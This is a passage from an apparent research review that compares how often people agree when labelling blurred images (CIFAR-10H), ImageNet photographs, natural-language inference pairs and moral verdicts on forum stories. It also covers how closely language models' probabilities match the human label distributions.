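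The two findings are compatible. The few pictures that a good classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, but it correctly labels most of the pictures people disagree about. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) used this difference by combining a network's probabilities with one randomly chosen human label per picture. The combination was more accurate than either the person or the network alone.

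### The baseline

The baseline for simple image categories is a majority share of about 95 percent, pairwise agreement of about 92 percent and a mean entropy of 0.17 nats. The first two figures are estimates, with the ranges given above.

The CIFAR-10H agreement figures come from paid strangers in a hurry, who had to choose one of ten words for each blurred picture. Agreement would be closer to 100 percent with sharp photographs of the same objects, and probably also with a "can't tell" button if the analysis set those answers aside. The figures are also little guide to agreement on categories with disputed boundaries, since CIFAR-10 has so few of them.

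If people agreed on moral verdicts 92 percent of the time, they would agree about as often as people sorting blurred photographs of animals and vehicles. If they agreed less often, researchers would need to check the procedure before concluding anything about morality, because hurried workers using these same ten classes agreed less than 74 percent of the time.

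## Fine-grained image categories: relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet's photographs are much clearer than CIFAR-10's, but its 1,000 categories are harder to tell apart. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, and called the result ReImageNet (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong. They also found that 33.3 percent of the pictures have several valid labels and that 3.8 percent fit none of the 1,000 categories.

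The 12 percent includes the 3.8 percent, because no label can be right for a picture without a listed object. Of the 6,036 original labels they count as wrong, 1,886 belong to pictures with no listed object, 2,763 to pictures with one valid label, and 1,387 to pictures with several. Only 57 percent of the pictures have a single valid label that matches the original.

Many of these errors come from how ImageNet's creators collected the labels, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) describe in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. The creators searched the web for each category by name and used the search term as each picture's initial label. Workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at a grid of pictures and selected those that contained the named object, ignoring anything else in view. The creators kept a picture if a convincing majority selected it. The workers never chose between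 categories and did not know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier, and a worker asked about one kind may well have selected a picture of another.

### Seven annotators and a shared table of definitions

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. Some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology, but none was an expert on wildlife species. The researchers sorted the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones, so that annotators would see easily confused categories together.

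Before labelling anything, an annotator looked through the pictures in each category of a group, read about the subject, and wrote a working definition of each category in a shared table. The definitions were based more on the pictures than on the dictionary. For example, one category is officially defined as the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all its pictures show corn. The annotators and researchers settled unclear cases in a group chat.

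Software also gave annotators suggestions, which they could accept, change or ignore. One program drew boxes around five likely objects in each picture, and another listed 20 likely categories with example photographs. The suggestions helped annotators spot objects they might have missed, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may also have nudged them towards particular labels.

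The researchers revised their guidelines repeatedly, although they had expected to write reliable ones in advance because earlier studies had already described ImageNet's problems. They first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found objects a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock in a picture of a fountain, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers then changed the rule to label only what stands out on first viewing. The annotators are now rechecking the pictures with the final guidelines and better software suggestions, and the researchers expect only minor changes.

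To check consistency, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them. Anyone who fell below the expected standard got feedback and reviewed their labels. This is a sensible way to produce a good dataset, but it removes disagreement, so the finished labels can't show how often seven people working separately would have disagreed.

### Earlier relabelling studies

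*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) produced a set of labels called ReaL, short for "reassessed labels". The researchers used six image classifiers to propose labels for each picture. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five paid raters saw each of these with up to eight proposed labels at a time. They answered yes or no for each label if they were 95 percent sure, and maybe otherwise. A statistical model then combined the answers, allowing for each rater's error rate. For animals, the model treated the original label as a sixth rater's answer, because the original labels drew indirectly on expert websites. The process left 3,163 pictures without a label.

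Also in 2020, Shankar and colleagues relied on experts. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that Shankar's team collected the predictions of 70 models for 20,000 pictures and had a panel of three people review each distinct prediction. About 20 percent of the pictures had more than one valid label.

Tsipras and colleagues studied 10,000 pictures, ten from each category. Ten models and the original label supplied about 14 candidate labels per picture. Crowd workers first judged each candidate separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40 percent of the pictures, they selected some other label at least as often as the original one. A new group of workers then saw the most popular candidates side by side, chose one label for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one. They accepted far fewer candidates than the first group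 had, so part of the apparent disagreement had come from asking about one label at a time.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag 5,440 pictures with suspicious labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each one matched the original label, the label the software suggested, both or neither. The researchers counted 2,916 errors, which is 5.8 percent of the ImageNet validation set. Experts later reviewed a sample that included unflagged pictures and found problems with 16 percent of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimated error rate to about 20 percent.

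Vasudevan and colleagues examined the 676 apparent mistakes that a single strong model made on Shankar and colleagues' 20,000 pictures. A panel of five voted separately on the predictions that no earlier panel had assessed, then discussed any picture on which they were not unanimous. Sometimes one panellist had found evidence that changed the outcome. In one case the model had labelled a car "taxi" when only its yellow colour suggested it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found photographs of taxis there with the same car model and licence plate design. They decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44 percent, were correct, unclear, or the result of a bad original label.

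### Why the rates differ

Volkov and colleagues compare their relabelling with four earlier efforts, which found several valid labels on 11.0 to 21.6 percent of pictures. The table gives these rates, along with rates for two kinds of problem with the original label, calculated from the picture counts in the same comparison. All percentages are shares of the pictures in the second column.

| Study | Pictures | Several labels | Original label rejected, another accepted | No label agreed |
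| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9% | 6% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 15% | 3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 (flagged) | 11.0% | 26% | 16% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8% | 4% |

The 11.0 percent is 597 of the 5,440 pictures that the software had flagged, so it is not comparable with the other figures. Those 597 pictures are only 1.2 percent of the whole validation set. The experts' later sample implies a rate of nearly 10 percent for the whole set, but they too judged only two labels per picture, so they could not record a third object, or a second object that the software had not proposed.

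The 14.9 percent is low for a different reason. Beyer and colleagues did not recheck half of the validation set, so those pictures kept their single original label, whatever else they showed. Of the pictures they did recheck, they report that about 29 percent showed several objects or belonged to a category with a synonym elsewhere on the list.

Volkov and colleagues report the highest rate, 33.3 percent, which they attribute to having begun by labelling everything in view. Their counting rules also affect the rate. They label a picture of an agaric, a kind of mushroom, as both "agaric" and "mushroom", and a woollen cardigan as both "cardigan" and "wool". At least 900 pictures have several labels that all describe a single object.

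Error rates depend just as much on the procedure. Tsipras and colleagues' untrained workers had to choose one label per object, so if they voted for the wrong breed of terrier, the original label counted as rejected even if it was right. Shankar and colleagues' experts judged whether each label was valid, an easier test to pass. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 15 and 2 percent.

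Northcutt and colleagues' figure of 20 percent is higher than the 12 percent in ReImageNet, but it includes pictures that fit both the original label and another. Without those pictures, the experts' sample gives an error rate of about 9 percent.

The relabelling studies also disagree with each other about particular pictures, despite using experts, crowds and careful procedures. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the earlier results and found that 57.2 percent of the validation set had reviews from more than one study. The studies gave identical labels to only 33 percent of the set, or about 58 percent of the pictures with more than one review. Requiring identical labels is a strict test, because two studies that both listed a desk and a mouse would fail it if one also listed the keyboard.

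### How the disputes ended

New information settled some disputes. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper". To a non-expert, this species looks almost the same as the sidewinder, an American rattlesnake that evolved separately in similar conditions. Volkov and colleagues searched the web for copies of the picture and traced it to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, which confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder. Most people could not have worked this out by looking at the photograph for longer. Anyone who had answered "viper" would presumably have changed their mind on learning where the picture came from, so the answer was a mistake rather than a difference of opinion.

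Other disputes ended when the researchers accepted several answers. One picture of a desk had the label "computer mouse". It shows a mouse, but also a keyboard, a space bar, a mobile phone, a T-shirt, a hooded sweatshirt, a window shade and the desk itself, and ImageNet has a category for each. Two people who answered "desk" and "mouse" would disagree only because the task allowed one label. Asking for the main object does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 pictures with more than one object, and on 650 of them most annotators chose a main object other than the one originally labelled. Allowing several labels resolves these disagreements, although people can still differ over which objects are noticeable enough to list.

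Volkov and colleagues settled a third group of disputes by stipulation. Their annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a toy or a gun. Everyone knew what the object was, so no further fact about it could answer this. The researchers decided to give a toy, drawing or sculpture the label of the thing it imitates and also mark it as a "rendition". This rule keeps the dinosaur category intact, because every picture of a triceratops is a rendition. Anyone who prefers a stricter definition of "gun" can use the mark to remove the toys. The rule was easy to accept partly because nobody had to give up a belief about guns. People may be less willing to settle a moral question this way.

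Renditions are rare. Of the 31,448 pictures with a single valid label, about 410 are marked only as renditions. Overlapping categories need rules more often. Kisel and colleagues listed 151 categories, in 48 groups, with problematic overlaps. For example, the definitions of "laptop" and "notebook" overlap, and people now use the two words interchangeably. The ReImageNet team treats a label from either category as correct for both.

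Settling many disputes over labels requires both a rule about what the word covers and a fact about what the image shows. In American English, "weasel" can mean the whole family that includes minks, polecats and ferrets, while British usage is narrower. Anyone counting mislabelled weasels has to choose a sense of the word first, and then needs someone who can identify the animals. For their 2024 study, Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel four of these categories. The original label was right for 68 percent of the images labelled mink, 44 percent of those labelled weasel, 32 percent of those labelled polecat and 2 percent of those labelled black-footed ferret. Most of the images in the last group showed domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own.

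A few disputes were never settled. The same expert marked 30 percent of the mink pictures as ambiguous, because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. Volkov and colleagues took white cream on someone's skin for body paint when the background was a festival and for sunscreen when it was a beach. They call these educated guesses. In such cases there is a fact about what the picture shows, but nobody can learn it from the picture alone.

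### When a model gave a different answer

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested how firmly their annotators would stand by their labels at an earlier stage of the ReImageNet work, when they had relabelled 31,250 pictures. They took the 2,972 pictures on which the annotators had rejected the original label in favour of others, and assigned them at random for a second review. The reviewers saw four sets of labels for each picture: the team's own, the original, and the answers of two models, one of which was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The sets appeared in random order, and the reviewers were not told where each came from.

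GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the team's on about 1,500 of these pictures. Where the team had assigned one label, reviewers adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the team's in 52.6 percent of cases, kept the team's label without adding GPT-4o's in 30.9 percent, and made some other change in the rest. Where the team had assigned several labels, reviewers adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in 49.5 percent of cases and kept the team's labels without adding it in 47.5 percent.

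The reviewers found the team's label completely wrong in 50.6 percent of cases where the picture had one label, but in only 8.7 percent of cases where it had several. In the pictures with several labels, most of the changes added an object that the first annotator had left out.

The pictures were also the hardest 5 percent or so of the collection, since each was included only if both the original label and the model's answer conflicted with the team's label. The researchers assigned pictures at random, so the reviewer was often not the person who had chosen the first label. A changed label might mean that someone recognized a mistake, or just that two people saw the picture differently. The reviewers can't have been deferring to a machine, since they didn't know which answer was the machine's. But people may change some labels on any second look, and measuring how many would require a review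 without the model's answers.

### From error rates to disagreement

An error rate measures how often labels differ from corrected labels, while a disagreement rate measures how often annotators differ from one another, so one can be high when the other is zero. According to Kisel and colleagues' 2024 study, every validation picture in the "canoe" category shows a kayak. If five annotators all labelled one of these pictures "canoe", they would agree and all be wrong. Annotators could also split evenly between "laptop" and "notebook" for the same picture, and the relabelling studies that accept either word would record no error.

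Each original ImageNet label was a search term that a crowd had approved, and each corrected label came from trained people who had discussed their definitions. Neither is one person's independent answer, so the finding that 12 percent of the labels are wrong does not mean that two people would disagree about 12 percent of the pictures.

The relabelling studies show where people have room to disagree. A third of ImageNet pictures have several valid labels, so annotators who must give only one can reasonably choose different ones. Annotators of CIFAR-10 have almost no such choice. How often people would actually differ depends on how prominent each object is. If a picture shows a large dog beside a small ball, nearly everyone might say "dog".

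Species and breeds are harder to label correctly than objects. Vasudevan and colleagues rechecked the answers of the best human labeller in Shankar and colleagues' study, counting any valid label as correct. That person was right on 99.0 percent of the pictures of objects and 95.4 percent of those of animals and other organisms.

Northcutt and colleagues' expert review provides the most direct measure of agreement between people. At least two experts looked at each of 1,934 pictures and chose among the same four options as the crowd workers. They agreed on 77 percent of the pictures before any discussion, and reached a consensus on all the rest after discussing them. Agreement expected by chance was about 54 percent, estimated from how often the experts settled on each option. It was this high because the original label was usually right.

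The 77 percent is probably too low for ImageNet as a whole, because the software had flagged nearly half of the pictures in the review but only 11 percent of the validation set. If the experts agreed at least as often on unflagged pictures as on flagged ones, their agreement on a random picture would be between 77 and 95 percent. That range includes the estimate of 92 percent for CIFAR-10H, but the experts had an easier task in some ways. They had four options instead of 1,000 categories, could look up anything unfamiliar, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each picture. Untrained people choosing from the full list in a few seconds would almost certainly agree less often.

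## Sentence meaning: natural-language inference

ImageNet's relabellers increased agreement partly by writing down what each category covered. Natural-language inference researchers have mostly chosen to leave the rules for their labels loose. By a rough estimate, two people give an ordinary sentence pair the same label 75 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for the blurry images in CIFAR-10H.

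### What counts as following

In formal logic, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Everyday readers are less strict. If they read that a man is boarding a plane with a suitcase, most would conclude that he is about to travel, though he might be a cleaner returning lost luggage.

The task's founders, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, therefore asked what a typical reader would infer to be "most likely true", given an ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge. They admitted that this definition was not yet mature. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed. In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued for a tighter definition that would limit how much knowledge of the world a reader may bring in and distinguish what a sentence entails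 from what it merely suggests. For example, "Some students came" suggests that others stayed away, but a speaker can add "in fact, all came" without contradiction.

Manning argued in 2006 that the natural-language inference task should feel natural to untrained annotators, because the aim is to model the inferences people make in practice, including those from what a text only suggests. Manning's ideal judges were "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not semanticists.

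The field never formally settled the question, but SNLI and MNLI followed Manning's approach in practice. Stricter rules would probably have raised agreement, as detailed guidelines did for hate speech, but revealed less about how people read. Even in the early years, careful judges sometimes disagreed. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) cites a 2005 re-annotation of one of the first collections, in which judges agreed on only 91 percent of the items left after the researchers had removed the problematic ones.

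### One group of readers or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked whether annotators' conflicting judgments are scattered around a single answer or fall into groups. Averaging the judgments recovers the answer if they are scattered, but misrepresents everyone if they fall into groups.

Fifty people on Mechanical Turk judged each of 500 short sentence pairs, 100 from each of five datasets. Annotators moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label, with the middle for statements that might or might not be true. In the example given to annotators, a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water. The slider belongs far to the right for "The woman is outside", far to the left for "The woman is in her living room", and in the centre for "The woman has brown hair".

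The researchers excluded 14 people whose ratings differed unusually from other people's, 37 who had given too few usable ratings, and any pair left with fewer than 15 ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is roughly how ratings should be distributed if there is one true answer and people miss it by random amounts. The other was a mixture of one or more bell curves. They then checked which model gave the ten held-out ratings a higher probability. A mixture that had only fitted chance patterns in the other ratings would do badly on this test.

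One curve was enough for most pairs. For about 20 percent, the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better. Few pairs had more than two sizeable groups. The answer to one divisive pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and the answer to another depended on whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

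The held-out ratings came from different people, so the test shows that a split reappears in a new sample, but not whether each person would give the same answer twice. Two curves can also fit the ratings better than one when there is only one opinion. Ratings that pile up at one end of the slider and tail off towards the middle don't form a bell curve, and the second curve may just be fitting the tail. On the other hand, removing the people whose ratings were most out of line probably made opinion look more united than it was.

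Readers might also disagree because an isolated sentence lacks context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made a second version of each by replacing one word with a related one. Annotators saw the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence.

People disagreed more when they were given more context. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. People who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When people read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, their ratings split into one group near "contradiction" and a smaller one near "neutral".

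Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, mainly because longer texts take more mental effort, which could scatter people's answers even if they understood the text the same way. They put more trust in a second measure, the advantage of the mixture over the single curve, which random scatter should not increase. It rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. The extra variance for paragraphs may therefore come mostly from mental effort, while the move from words to sentences seems to have produced more real splits. More context did not bring people closer together at either step, and adding detail to a moral story may not either.

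### ChaosNLI and its selected items

The loom pair comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset by Nie and colleagues with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About a third of the items come from a related task, abductive inference, in which annotators read the beginning and end of a very short story and choose which of two sentences better explains what happened in between.

| Items | How chosen | Labels per item | Majority label changed | Mean entropy (nats) | Highest possible entropy |
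| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,514 from SNLI | Three of five earlier annotators agreed | 100 | 25.0% | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 1,599 from MNLI | Three of five earlier annotators agreed | 100 | 31.8% | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| 1,532 abductive | Whole development set | 100 | 10.6% | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 100 from SNLI (pilot) | All five earlier annotators agreed | 50 | not reported | 0.21 | 1.10 |

The change rates of 25 and 32 percent apply only to pairs on which exactly three of the five earlier annotators had agreed. SNLI and MNLI each have a development set of about 10,000 pairs, which researchers use to test models while building them. The known changes affect 3.8 percent of the full SNLI set and 5.1 percent of the full MNLI set. The true rates are probably a little higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the pairs on which four or five annotators had agreed.

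Some of the changes involved near ties, but others were large, as with the woman wearing headphones. If only 7 percent of people would say that she is definitely listening to music, a majority of a five-person panel would still choose that answer about three times in a thousand. A set of 10,000 pairs can easily contain several such chance majorities, and the selection rule picks them out.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did not select their pairs for disagreement, but found higher rates of change than the 3.8 and 5.1 percent above. When they divided the slider into thirds, the most common answer differed from the original label on 21 percent of their SNLI pairs and 29 percent of their MNLI pairs. The change of format probably explains some of this. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also drew on training data, where most SNLI labels come from one person. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lost in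 Inference* that SNLI's creators had workers write a statement to fit each label, and got extra labels for only about a tenth of the pairs.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the splits depended on which 100 people they asked. They had a separate group of 100 people label a random sample of 200 items from each of the three sources. The two groups' label distributions were very close, and their majority labels matched on 94 percent of the SNLI items, 86 percent of the MNLI items and 97 percent of the abductive items. So 100 votes were not enough to settle the gold label for about one in seven of the selected MNLI items.

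Obvious errors account for little of the disagreement. For *Distributed NLI* (2021), Zhou, Nie and Bansal, who also built ChaosNLI, searched 100 of the MNLI items for labels that would be wrong on almost any reading. Only four items had more than ten such labels out of 100, and none had more than 16. The count leaves out other labels that annotators might withdraw on reflection, which a later dataset called VariErr investigates.

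### How much people disagree about ordinary pairs

The entropies in the table needed converting because Nie and colleagues appear to report theirs in bits, though they don't give a logarithm base. They report 0.80 for the SNLI items and 0.31 for the pilot. They also report that the entropy of the SNLI distributions is, on average, 0.546 below that of an even three-way split. Subtracting 0.546 from the maximum of 1.099 nats leaves 0.553 nats, or 0.80 bits, which matches the published figure. Comparing the pilot's 0.31 directly with CIFAR-10H's 0.17 nats would make the gap look much larger than it is.

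The pilot's figure is 0.21 in nats. So sentence pairs on which five people had agreed still produced slightly more disagreement than the average blurred picture, with about 50 labels per item in both cases. Slips could explain this, because if about 5 in 100 annotators picked a wrong label on each pair, that alone would give an entropy of about 0.21. Nie and colleagues' trained annotators slipped more often than that, with their accuracy levelling off at 92 percent on the easy test items.

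The abductive set is the only part of ChaosNLI that Nie and colleagues did not select for agreement or disagreement. Most of its items either produce near-consensus or split people almost evenly, and Nie and colleagues expect the full SNLI and MNLI sets to look similar. But the abductive set has two labels instead of three, its creators had filtered it to make it hard for models, and its 10.6 percent change rate is how often the new majority label differed from a single original label.

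The original five labels per pair give a better estimate for SNLI as a whole. Exactly three of the five agreed on about 15 percent of the development set, no label had a majority on about 2 percent, and at least four agreed on the remaining 83 percent. Pairwise agreement is therefore at most 90 percent, the figure if all five labels had matched throughout that 83 percent.

A more realistic figure depends on how often all five people agree and how often one dissents. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people label each of 225 SNLI pairs. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and four agreed on 68. If the 83 percent divides in the same ratio, pairwise agreement for SNLI is about 76 percent. The MNLI counts give almost the same result. The true figure may be a little higher, because Riedler and colleagues used only pairs originally labelled "neutral", which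 may be harder than average. The range of 75 to 80 percent is based on these estimates. Chance agreement is about a third, since the three labels are about equally common.

Riedler and colleagues also directly link the image and language baselines. SNLI's first sentences are captions of photographs, so each statement can be judged against either the caption or the photograph. The same five people did both, always seeing the caption first, and explained every answer. The photographs did not detectably reduce disagreement, even though they show things that captions omit. Pairwise agreement was 73 percent with captions and 69 percent with photographs, and the corresponding difference in entropy was too small to distinguish from chance. With photographs, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85.

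Text alone therefore can't explain the lower agreement on sentence pairs. People seem to disagree about whether a statement is true of a scene both when they read about the scene and when they look at it. However, the items were not typical, because the researchers had chosen them so that the photograph would often change the answer. Most of the annotators were also not native English speakers.

Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed. When they split three to two on a caption, their average confidence was 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of these splits.

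### Why people disagree

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items, plus 60 MNLI items on which the original annotators had reached no majority. They identified ten sources of disagreement and grouped them into three classes.

The largest class is uncertainty about what the sentences mean. In one item, a speaker complains that a place, apparently a stadium, is too small because it holds only about forty thousand people. Three of the five original annotators said it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people", and two said that statement contradicts the text. Other items in this class depend on a probable inference. In one, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 accepted that Sir James thinks it absurd, and 35 said the text leaves this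 undecided.

In the second class, the instructions leave something unspecified. One text says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the statement says that her husband did. Annotators who assume that both sentences refer to the same office-holder see a contradiction, while those who allow that the two men could have held the office at different times do not. Of the hundred labels, 24 were entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction. In some items, annotators had to judge whether one question follows from another, though a question is neither true nor false. Given "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people answered "neutral" and 40 "contradiction".

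The third class is annotators' habits, such as overlooking small additions. One statement repeated a text's figure for empty hospital beds but added "said the report". The text mentioned no report, yet 97 of 100 people accepted the statement. Only 7 accepted a statement that added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment. Annotators also tend to accept statements that reuse most of the text's words.

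Jiang and de Marneffe looked for possible sources of disagreement in the ChaosNLI items, and an item could have several. About 68 percent of the sources they found concern sentence meaning, 20 percent the instructions and 12 percent annotators' habits. These figures rest on the two linguists' judgements about what could divide readers, since they could not question the annotators. The possible sources often had little effect. On a quarter of the items with small additions, at least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label.

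Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that similar splits can have different causes. People may all think that Sir James probably agrees and differ only over whether "probably" is enough for entailment. In the Nur Jahan example, people have different situations in mind, and each answer may be right for one of them. Neither case requires a lasting difference of opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider let people express "probably" directly, which should have reduced the first kind of disagreement, yet about a fifth of their pairs still seemed to divide people into two groups.

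Words such as "not", "every" and "most" explain little of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find these and similar words in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI items. Sorting the statements by their logical structure explained less than 4 percent of the variation in label entropy, and adding more detailed features raised this only to 5 percent. Most of the items had already divided a small panel, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary sentences. Still, the connection should have been stronger if people disagreed mainly because some of them misapplied logic.

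### Ambiguity and tighter rules

Jayaweera and Dorr argue that researchers should separate ambiguity in the sentences themselves from disagreement that clearer instructions would remove. In one of their examples, the statement "John doesn't know Mary" seems to contradict the text "John likes Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance. They propose that a system should first detect such an ambiguity, then write out the possible readings, then judge what follows from each. They acknowledge that no established method distinguishes ambiguity from other sources of disagreement, and that no dataset labels it.

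The line between the two is also less clear than their proposal requires. They classify probable inferences, such as the one about Sir James, as ambiguity in the text. But under the strict definition that Zaenen and colleagues favoured, a nod does not entail agreement, so the answer is "neutral". Probable inferences are a source of disagreement in 165 of the roughly 440 ChaosNLI items for which Jiang and de Marneffe identified a cause. A tighter definition could therefore remove much of the recorded disagreement without anyone changing their mind about cases like Sir James's.

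Other items would remain difficult. No general rule about inference can settle whether forty thousand is "many", and a rule for that word would not cover thousands of other vague words. Restricting the subject matter does not guarantee agreement either. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) applies the task to mathematical writing and concludes that experts still have room to disagree.

### Whether models predict the split

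A language model usually gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can compare with the share of people who chose that answer. Nie and colleagues made this comparison for nine models available in 2020, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Two separate groups of people were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 apart on MNLI. The closest model was 0.22 from the human distribution on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI. Giving every label a probability of one third would have been 0.30 away on MNLI, slightly closer than any of the models.

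Madaan and colleagues found that six Llama and Mistral models came closer to the human distributions than the 2020 models had, and that larger models generally came closer than smaller ones. All six were still much further from people than two groups of people are from each other. The researchers also examined 40 MNLI items that the largest model had supposedly got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one.

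Newer models write out their reasoning before answering. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven of these on ChaosNLI. Reasoning moved six of the seven closer to the human distribution on SNLI and MNLI, and all seven closer on the abductive items. To find out why, they gave each model reasoning written by the others. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy but only 9 percent of the variation in distance from the human distribution. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model was given the text. The reasoning text determined the top answer but had much less influence on how the model divided the remaining probability.

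Another approach uses several explanations instead of one line of reasoning. In *EVADE* (2025), models write explanations for different labels and then discard the weaker ones. The labels of the remaining explanations matched ChaosNLI's distributions better than those of the full set, unless the filter was too strict.

Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that read text and images, and found that the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement. The median correlation was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs. Like Chen and colleagues, they tested only models with downloadable weights, so neither study shows how well the strongest proprietary systems would do.

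Both studies also took the probabilities from a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. These probabilities may reflect the model's confidence in its own answer instead of a forecast of how other people would answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) similarly criticizes a 2023 study, which found models poor at predicting disagreement about inference, for not telling the models to consider that people might disagree. A person who is certain that a nod proves nothing about Sir James's opinion could still predict, if asked, that most readers would take it as agreement.

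## Measuring moral labels on the same scale

Researchers collect three kinds of moral label. For a verdict, annotators judge whether an act was wrong, or who was in the wrong. For a choice, they pick which of two options somebody should take, or which of two acts is worse. For a moral-content label, they identify which value a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, without judging whether the text is right. An annotator can label a tweet about loyalty to the police as "loyalty" even if they find the tweet repellent. Pooling the three kinds would mix disagreement about conduct with disagreement about what words like "purity" cover.

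Two people agree about two thirds of the time on moral verdicts or choices with two possible answers. They agree 75 to 80 percent of the time on ordinary sentence pairs, even though those have three possible answers. But most of the moral items came from cases that somebody had already found hard, and people disagree about as much on sentence pairs chosen for being contested as they do on the moral items.

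### Verdicts on forum stories

Scruples is the largest collection of verdicts. Lourie and colleagues gathered 626,714 votes on its 32,766 stories, an average of about 19 per story. The median is only eight, because the average is raised by a few popular stories that drew thousands of votes.

In a sample of 2,500 stories set aside for testing models during development, voters blamed the other party in 54.4 percent of votes and the writer in 29.8 percent. They blamed nobody in 8.9 percent, blamed everybody in 4.8 percent, and asked for more information in the remaining 2.1 percent. Two votes drawn from unrelated stories would match about 40 percent of the time, which is the agreement expected by chance.

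Eight votes are a poor guide to how a whole community would divide. Lourie and colleagues handle this with a method called BEST, short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. It estimates the score of an ideal predictor, one that knows what share of the community would choose each verdict but not how any particular reader will vote. It works as follows:

1. Use all the stories together to estimate how verdict shares vary from one story to the next. The method assumes that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard mathematical family for sets of shares that add up to 1.
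2. For each story, combine this general pattern with the story's own votes. The result is a range of plausible shares, narrow for a story with thousands of votes and wide for one with five.
3. Draw shares from that range thousands of times, score each draw as a prediction, and average the scores.

All seven voters on the closed-door story blamed the salesperson. By a rough calculation from the published figures, BEST would estimate the share of the whole community that blames the salesperson at about 88 percent instead of 100. In simulations where Lourie and colleagues knew the right answer, the method's cross-entropy estimates were off by at most about 1 percent, even with three votes per story.

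| Predictor (test stories) | Macro F1 (1 is perfect) | Cross-entropy (0 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for all five verdicts | 0.161 | 1.609 |
| Best results from models tested in 2020 | 0.305 | 1.030 |
| People | 0.490 | |
| Ideal predictor, estimated by BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 |

Macro F1 compares a single guess with the verdict that got the most votes, and gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. Even the ideal predictor scores well below 1, because a story's few voters may happen to favour a verdict that most of the community would reject.

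Cross-entropy is more useful for comparing tasks. When readers disagree, even a predictor that gives the exact shares has a cross-entropy above zero, and on average it equals the entropy of the shares. BEST's figure of 0.742 nats therefore also estimates the average entropy of the verdicts on a forum story, already corrected for small panels. It is more than four times the 0.17 nats of CIFAR-10H. It also matches the 0.74 nats of Nie and colleagues' contested MNLI pairs, although five verdicts allow higher entropy than three labels do.

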